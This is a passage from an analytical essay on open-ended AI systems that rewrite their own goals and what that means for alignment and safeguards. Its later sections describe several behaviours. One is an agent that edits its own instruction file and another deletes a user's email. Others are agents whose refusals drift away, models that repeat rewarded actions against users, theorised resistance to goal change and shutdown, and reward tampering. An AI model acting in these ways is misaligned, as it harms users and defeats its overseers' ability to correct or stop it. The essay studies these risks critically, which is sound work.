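This shows that a new space is compatible with an old standard, but not that using the old standard will lead to the right space. Once a change has happened, anyone can describe it as a step in some larger search, just as they can redescribe a series of goals as one fixed goal. The model helps a designer only if the upper search can be written before it runs. A general programming language partly meets this requirement, because it can express every rule a computer could follow without anyone listing them. But an evaluator still has to tell promising rulebooks from useless ones, so the verifier gap also exists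 at the upper level.

The Gödel machine takes the idea furthest. It changes its code only if it can prove that the change is better by its current utility function. Schmidhuber lets people choose that function, which could be the total reward the machine can expect over its lifetime. The machine could then acquire new concepts and new methods of judging them, all to serve its original goal.

Gödel's work implies that some improvements may be impossible to prove even with unlimited computing power, and Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore them. He adds that people couldn't do much with them either, but people often adopt a method because it has worked, without any proof. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* takes the limitation as a reason to let a system revise its purposes without such a proof.

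But the limitation comes from requiring proof, and a system can drop that requirement and keep its goal. The Darwin Gödel Machine accepts changes based on test results. A system with a fixed utility function could do the same, though it would sometimes make a change that turns out to be harmful.

Mathematics shows how much room for novelty a fixed standard can leave. The rules for checking a proof can stay the same while people define new concepts and prove things about them. The logician Alonzo Church showed that no program can decide, for every statement, whether it follows from axioms rich enough for arithmetic. So no fixed method can make all of mathematics routine.

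In 2026 AI systems solved famous mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and computers checked many of the proofs step by step. Cao and Yang place systems that prove theorems under a fixed checker on the second-lowest of their four levels of "innovation autonomy", because people supply the language and the test. The results show that a fixed standard of correctness allows deep discoveries, but not that it can sustain invention by itself, since people had set most of the problems and a checker accepts trivial theorems as well as important ones.

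### A limit that changing goals cannot escape

Both sides face the same limit. Suppose a program has N possible states, receives nothing from outside and always does the same thing in the same state. After N steps it has been in N + 1 states, counting the first, so at least one has occurred twice. From then on it repeats everything it did between those two occasions.

The goals of a program with finite memory are part of its state, so rewriting them doesn't stop it from eventually repeating itself. A program that sets three on/off switches can produce eight designs. With one goal and no other memory, it must return to an earlier design within eight steps and then repeat the same cycle. A fourth switch that records which of two goals it is pursuing lets it return to an old design with a different goal and do something new, but there are only 16 combinations, so it must repeat one within 16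 steps. Changing goals may double the length of the run, but so could using the fourth switch to record some fact about past designs.

A program with unlimited memory need not repeat itself, since it can count upwards. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* proves a limit on novelty that applies even to such a program. It measures novelty by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that reproduces the output. Suppose 1,000 bits describe a program and its starting state. Reproducing its first 2,000 outputs takes those bits, about 22 more to specify the number 2,000, and a small constant. If every output added at least one bit of new information, reproducing them would take at least 2,000 bits. The program therefore can't keep adding new information at that rate.

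The theorem gives no reason to prefer changing goals over keeping them, because a program that rewrites its goals is still a program, and the rewriting follows from its starting state. The measure also differs from novelty to an observer. A string of coin tosses keeps adding information, but an observer learns nothing from it, as with the television showing noise. The paper grants that a short program can produce results that look new for as long as anyone watches. It suggests that new information could come from outside, including from other agents, but adds that a finite group of finite agents must also cycle unless it has an external memory with no fixed limit.

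### Rules that depend on the system's own state

*Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms* (Adams, Zenil and colleagues, 2016) tests whether changing a system's rules postpones repetition. It uses *elementary cellular automata*, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. A rule sets each cell's next value based on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. A row of seven cells has 2⁷ = 128 states, so under any one rule it must repeat a state within 128 steps.

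The researchers called one row the "organism" and changed its rule in three ways:

- *State-dependent*: a second row, the "environment", runs under a fixed rule. Whenever a pattern such as 101 is at least as common in the organism as in the environment, the organism's output for that pattern flips.
- *Environment-driven*: the environment has eight cells, and their values become the organism's eight outputs.
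- *Random*: each output has a 50% chance of flipping at every step.

They counted a run as open-ended if the organism's states or rules took longer to repeat than any fixed rule would allow, and if no fixed rule could have produced the same sequence of states. These are the shares of sampled runs that passed, with organism and environment equally wide in the state-dependent version:

| Cells in the organism | Fixed rule | State-dependent | Environment-driven | Random |
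|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 0.02% | 42.47% | 7.42% |
| 5 | 0% | 3.41% | 10.43% | 2.76% |
| 7 | 0% | 1.06% | 0.70% | 0.00047% |

With eight cells, neither the environment-driven nor the random version produced any cases. Adams and colleagues conclude that only state-dependent rules keep working as the system grows. They suggest that understanding open-ended evolution may require dropping the usual separation between a system's states and its fixed laws.

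The zeros for fixed rules follow from the definition, which excludes fixed rules from the start. In the state-dependent version, the procedure for changing the rule is itself a fixed rule. The whole system is also finite, and "unbounded" here means lasting more than 128 steps. With seven cells in each row, the two rows and the organism's rule take 22 binary digits to describe, so the system must repeat within 2²², or about 4.2 million, steps.

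The results depended heavily on the size of the environment. When it was half as wide as the organism, no state-dependent run passed at any width. For a seven-cell organism, the share of runs that passed rose from 1.06% with an environment of equal width to 5.34% with one two and a half times as wide. This fits the view that the surroundings set the limit, since systems that rewrote their own rules still never passed when their environment was too small.

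The results are harder to apply to goals, because a cellular automaton's rule determines what happens next and nothing in the experiment scores the outcome. Meeting the experiment's definitions also doesn't require invention in the ordinary sense. *The Effects of Interaction Functions Between Two Cellular Automata* (2020), a follow-up study, notes that they don't require individual states to become more complex. Adams and colleagues found that state-dependent runs were generally more complex than fixed-rule ones, but they didn't test whether an observer could learn anything from the state-dependent runs.

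### Never ending, or lasting long enough

A process that must eventually end may still continue beyond the lifetimes of everyone who cares about it. Taylor, following Banzhaf and colleagues, distinguishes *theoretical* open-endedness, which has no end even in principle, from *effective* open-endedness, which produces enough novelty for the purpose at hand. Taylor is interested in the effective kind.

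A program with 100 on/off switches has about 10³⁰ states. Visiting all of them at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. Any ordinary computer has billions of switches, so the fact that its number of states is finite does not alone give a practical reason to expect its inventions to run out.

But N steps is only the longest a program could run before repeating a state. If each state's successor were chosen at random when the program was built, the first repeat would typically come after about 1.25 × √N steps. For 100 switches, that is about 16 days. For 300 switches, it would again be far longer than the age of the universe. Even so, a program can run that long without repeating a state and still produce nothing interesting. Tierra stopped producing new kinds of behaviour when almost all its possible programs were still untried.

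In practice, the disagreement is therefore about how long a fixed goal keeps producing useful novelty. Those who think goals must change have to show that the novelty runs out soon enough to matter, and those who think a fixed goal is enough have to show that it lasts long enough. The mathematical results don't settle this. A company that wants better batteries for the next fifty years needs to know whether its program will run out of good ideas in five years or in sixty, and it can't learn that from a proof about what happens after 10³⁰ steps.

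## Which kinds of goal change threaten alignment?

A battery program could go on inventing for fifty years and still let its owners down if its goals changed along the way. But a program that picks a new subgoal every week is much less worrying than one that rewrites its own standard of success. The table lists four kinds of change, from the mildest to the most serious:

| What changes | What people can inspect | How they can undo it | What safety methods need to stay fixed |
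|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoals | The plan and the score it serves | Cancel the plan | The final score |
| Rewards, under a fixed test | The reward's code and its test results | Delete the reward and the agents that trained on it | The test |
| The evaluator | The old and new code, and how each ranks the same candidates | Restore the old code and rejudge everything the new one let in | The evaluator itself |
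| Learned dispositions | Behaviour, and any notes the system keeps | Go back to an earlier copy, if someone kept one | The trained model |

A *disposition* is a tendency to act in a certain way, such as refusing dangerous requests. A system may have a disposition even if no line of its code describes it.

### Changes that people can read

Choosing subgoals is ordinary problem solving. Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) point out in *Acceptable Misalignment* that some robots already break an assigned task into smaller ones and choose which skills to build first. If the battery program plans a month of work on electrolytes, its engineers can read the plan and cancel it. The plan may be a bad one, such as skipping the fire tests to save money. But the final score hasn't changed, so the engineers can still use it to judge the plan and the finished cells.

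A system that writes its own rewards needs closer watching, because each reward trains an agent to do something that nobody specifically requested. Habitats, the system Bolouri and colleagues built, keeps a reward if the agent trained on it masters it better than any other agent does. It could therefore keep a reward for causing damage as easily as one for galloping. People can at least read each reward program. Each new reward also gets a new agent, so deleting the pair removes both the reward and the behaviour it taught, though later rewards may be descended from the deleted one. If one agent had trained on all the rewards in turn, deleting a bad reward would not remove the behaviour the agent had learned from it.

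Editing the evaluator is more serious because it changes what counts as a mistake. When the battery company switched from scoring cells on whole-life energy to scoring them on first-year energy, cell A overtook cell B, and a report that used the new rule would have shown nothing wrong. Engineers who kept the old code could score the same cells under both rules, but they would have to re-evaluate every design the program had accepted since the change. Benchmarks and frozen models of human preferences can't help if the system can replace them.

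Being able to read a change helps only if someone looks. *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file describing how the agent should behave. The file was readable, but nobody noticed the change in behaviour for two weeks, long enough for about fourteen rounds of edits.

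### Drift without an edit

An agent's dispositions can change while all its written goals stay the same. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave a coding agent three rounds of practice on real software problems and let it keep notes on strategies from its attempts. The underlying model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, did not change. Without the notes, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code and completed the rest. With the notes in its prompt, it refused 54.4%, completed 20.6%, and neither refused nor completed the remaining 25%.

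Deleting the notes should bring the refusals back. But the researchers compared an agent with notes to one without, so the result doesn't show whether the agent had learned something harmful or whether any long list of coding advice would have made it more likely to write code.

Changes made by retraining the model itself are harder to undo. Shao and colleagues also trained models for 200 steps with *Absolute Zero*, a method in which a model learns from programming problems it sets itself. They tested the models' safety every ten steps and saw it decline gradually. Some were base models, which normally have little safety training to lose.

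*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) reports a similar decline in three models that initially refused 96–99% of harmful requests. After 500 steps of *Absolute Zero* or another self-training method, they refused about 70–75%, with most of the decline in the first 200 steps. The paper suggests a fundamental tension between capability and safety. A simpler explanation, at least for *Absolute Zero*, is that its reward gives no credit for refusing harmful requests, so training does nothing to preserve refusals. If this is right, the models drifted even though the reward stayed fixed, because it didn't cover refusals.

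A model that refuses less often may have lost a habit rather than gained a new goal. Another of Shao and colleagues' experiments comes closer to a change of goal. They wrote 40 cases in which an agent's memory showed which past actions had earned good feedback, then gave the agent a new request where repeating the successful action could do harm. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, repeated what had worked before, against the interests of the people they were serving. In one medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro only reassured a person who had been shot and suggested deep breathing.

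These agents behaved as if their goal were to get good feedback. But the researchers invented the histories, so the experiment can't show how often real work would produce such a misleading memory. A simulation in which the memory built up through conversations gave similar results.

People can read and delete an agent's notes. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes a way to isolate the effect of these notes. Researchers keep the language model fixed, let agents gain experience on web and household tasks, and compare how often the agents carry out harmful instructions before and after. A change in a model's weights is harder to read, and people may have to infer it from behaviour. Developers who end safety training before release and then test only once assume that no such change will happen afterwards.

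### Does open-endedness make alignment a different problem?

Sheth and colleagues argue that alignment is a distinct problem for open-ended AI because open-ended systems "do not optimize a fixed, explicitly specified objective". Researchers usually start from an objective that people wrote, then check whether it captures what people meant and whether the system learned it. With an open-ended system, designers would instead have to work out which values the whole process encodes and strengthens, including any that emerge when agents, tools and environments interact.

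This doesn't follow from their definition of open-endedness, which comes from Hughes and colleagues and concerns artifacts and an observer, not goals. It also doesn't fit all of their examples. They mention that FunSearch needed about a million iterations to discover a useful bin-packing rule, but a fixed evaluator scored its programs throughout. Habitats and Hyperagents, Zhang and colleagues' self-editing system, also keep their top-level rules fixed. The usual alignment questions still apply to these systems, starting with whether the top-level rule captures what people want.

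Sheth and colleagues have a stronger argument about time. Let L(t, T) be how badly an observer at time t expects a later artifact T to fit human values, and let ε be the most that people will accept. The approval people give at time t fails if

L(t, T) ≤ ε but L(t, T′) > ε

for some still later artifact T′. Suppose the battery company approves its program because this year's cells pass a fire test designed for liquid electrolytes. A few years later the program switches to a solid material that fails in a different way. The lifetime score is the same as ever, but the old approval is no longer good evidence that the cells are safe.

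People therefore need to repeat their safety tests even when the goal is fixed, and sometimes to design new ones. But novelty need not lead to harm. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion doesn't follow from novelty and learnability alone, and a program that invented crossword puzzles forever might never make a dangerous one. They also say that a fixed reward gives people some basis for predicting behaviour, because training makes high-reward behaviour more likely. This is an advantage of keeping the top-level rule fixed, but it doesn't help people predict behaviour the rule doesn't measure.

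### When would an agent protect its own goals?

An agent that can foresee a change to its goals may try to prevent it. Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argues that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gives the example of an agent that loves books. If a fault or a malicious suggestion gave it the goal of burning books, its future self would destroy what it now wants to keep, so its present goal gives it a reason to guard against the change.

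In Everitt and colleagues' study of chess-playing agents, this reasoning holds for an agent that foresees the effects of an edit and judges the future by its *current* utility function, but not for one that judges by the new function.

Bill Hibbard proved only that at least one optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified. Everitt and colleagues later proved that, for an agent of the right kind, every optimal policy avoids edits that matter. This result doesn't require the designers to penalise self-modification, so the agent can still accept an edit that only makes its code faster.

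The same reasoning leads an agent with a wrong goal to resist correction. Omohundro adds that a chess robot would try to stop people from turning it off, because it can't play chess when it is off. Barriers around its code might not hold either, since a sufficiently intelligent system would treat them as problems to solve.

Sometimes an agent's present goal gives it a reason to change that goal. Omohundro credits one such case to Carl Shulman. Suppose a rival would gain 10 by stealing from the agent, but if the agent retaliated, the rival would lose 20 and the agent would lose another 5. Once the theft has happened, retaliating only makes the agent worse off, so the rival expects no retaliation. If the agent visibly rewrites its goal to value retaliation, the rival expects to lose 10 overall and doesn't steal.

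*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) also argues that an agent might change its utility function to cooperate and bargain better. The theorem excludes these cases by assuming that an edit to the agent doesn't itself affect what the agent later observes, such as a rival's response.

The theorem also assumes that the agent chooses perfectly, but small errors in choosing can become large ones. Suppose each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, and an agent can get a reward of at most 1 per step, so its whole future is worth at most 10. If it accepts any plan within 0.1 of the best, it could accept an edit that leaves it with no reward from 44 steps later onward, because when it makes the edit, those later steps are worth at most 10 × 0.9⁴⁴, or about 0.097. An agent that couldn't edit itself would choose again when it reached that point,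 where getting no further reward could mean losing as much as 10.

The theorem doesn't cover ordinary learning either. Everitt and colleagues treat a standard learning algorithm as a single policy that turns past experience into actions, so they don't count learning as self-modification. The coding agent that stopped refusing harmful requests was using its past experience, and it had no explicit utility function to protect. A proof that ideal agents preserve their goals therefore gives little reason to expect that language-model agents will keep their dispositions.

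### When the fixed goal is the danger

Omohundro imagines a chess program whose goal is to maximise the number in its win counter. It can succeed by changing the number without playing chess. Researchers call this *wireheading*, after experiments in which rats gave up food to keep pressing a button that stimulated the pleasure centres of their brains.

Everitt and Hutter (2016) argue in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* that agents that learn from rewards have an incentive to interfere with the sensor that reports the reward. Such an agent can tamper with the reward signal without changing its utility function, so the theorem about self-modification does not protect against this.

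Everitt and Hutter propose an agent that treats rewards as evidence about an unknown utility function, and they constrain its actions to remove the incentive to tamper with the rewards. The agent's estimate of its goal changes as it learns, and if the evidence is good, the estimate moves closer to what people want. Forbidding every change of goal would prevent this correction as well as harmful changes.

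Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied agents that could use a "delusion box" to control their own inputs. The box undermined agents that sought rewards, a set goal or accurate predictions. The agent that sought knowledge behaved as expected, presumably because it would learn nothing from observations it had chosen itself.

This is one reason to make learning the fixed goal of an inventive system. But an agent that values only knowledge has no reason to be careful. The battery program might learn most by puncturing and overheating cells until they caught fire, which is useful in a laboratory but dangerous in a van on the road.

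Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping exploration within a small distance of behaviour already known to be safe. How well this works depends on whether the safe region can grow. If it never grows, the search may run out of new things to try, as MAP-Elites does when its grid is full. If it grows after every experiment that causes no visible harm, a long series of small steps could lead the system to almost any behaviour.

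A fixed test also preserves any mistakes in the data behind it. Zhang and colleagues point out that their paper-reviewing agents learn from past human decisions. If those decisions were biased, the agents will reproduce the bias and may worsen its effects. Correcting this would mean changing the test, which only the researchers can do.

### The case of human evolution

Ecoffet and colleagues use human evolution to argue that departing from the original goal can be good. Reason presumably evolved because it helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. People then used it to question whether their desires were worth having, and to build cultures and institutions with other aims. Ecoffet and colleagues think "nearly everything of moral worth" came from this.

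Ecoffet and colleagues contrast this with the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It might take over the planet's resources to do so, even if it understood how trivial the goal was. A machine that could outgrow a bad goal, as people partly outgrew theirs, might be safer. They therefore suggest that designers may sometimes want agents to go beyond the incentives that produced them, and that this could conflict with the usual aim of keeping an AI system's incentives close to our own.

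The example is also a warning for designers, though, because they are in the position of evolution, not of the people it produced. Birth control is a failure by the standard of reproduction, but people approve of it because they judge it by the values they ended up with. An AI system that outgrew our goals might approve of its new ones just as sincerely, whatever the consequences for us. Unlike evolution, designers have wishes that such a system could frustrate.

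The example also doesn't show that reflection reliably leads to good goals. It is a single case, and the people judging the result are products of it. But a designer who prevents every departure from the original objective is assuming that the objective was right, and that assumption would have been a mistake for anyone who made reproduction the only human goal. Unlike evolution, designers can examine a departure before deciding whether to keep it, provided they can still stop the system.

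### Safeguards for systems that make their own goals

The Habitats researchers kept their experiments inside isolated simulations and retained the code and records of each run. For use in the real world, Bolouri and colleagues call for the following:

- isolation from other systems and restricted permissions
- independent evaluation
- human approval before deployment
- reliable ways to halt the system and return to an earlier version

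Another incident that Sheth and colleagues cite, involving an OpenClaw agent, shows why the last item matters. A user had told the agent to ask for confirmation before acting. When its working memory filled up, the software compressed the earlier conversation and dropped that instruction. The agent began deleting the user's email, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. Returning to an earlier version of the agent would have restored the instruction but not the email, so people need to limit what an agent can do as well as keep old copies of it.

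The Hyperagents experiments had similar protections. Zhang and colleagues ran the agents' code in containers with no general access to outside networks and with limits on time, memory and computing power. They logged every prompt, tool call and code change, and kept the evaluator out of the agents' reach. The agents never saw the final test problems. Zhang and colleagues say hiding these problems prevents the agents from learning the answers but doesn't stop them from gaming the problems they practise on. They recommend human oversight and varied tests that people refresh periodically.

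People can use logs to find a bad subgoal or reward, and a system can't easily rewrite an evaluator outside its reach, but neither measure would necessarily reveal a drift in dispositions. An evaluation that tested only programming could have missed the fall in refusals that Shao and colleagues measured, because the agent might have written better programs while becoming more willing to write harmful ones. Evaluators therefore have to test for behaviour that the system's own objective doesn't cover, and keep testing as the system learns.

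Reviewing changes takes time that people may not have. If a system makes 100 changes a day and its engineers can review 10, they will be 900 changes behind after ten days. Zhang and colleagues warn that self-improving systems could change far faster than people can audit them, and that safeguards like their own may become impractical as the systems grow more capable. Cao and Yang want evaluators that develop along with the concepts they judge, so people would have to review changes to the evaluator too.

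Van Lier and colleagues think full alignment is impossible because people disagree about values, values change, and engineers may be unable to capture them fully in a machine. They propose asking instead when the remaining risk is acceptable. They compare this to designing a playground, where children will sometimes fall, but designers can make sure they don't fall far or land on anything hard. They think the remaining risk should be limited and justified, and people should be able to revise their assessment of it.

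The last condition is especially hard to meet for a system that changes its own goals. A playground changes little between inspections, but a system like Hyperagents may rewrite itself many times. People would have to decide in advance which changes are large enough to require a new inspection, and the system would have to wait for the result.
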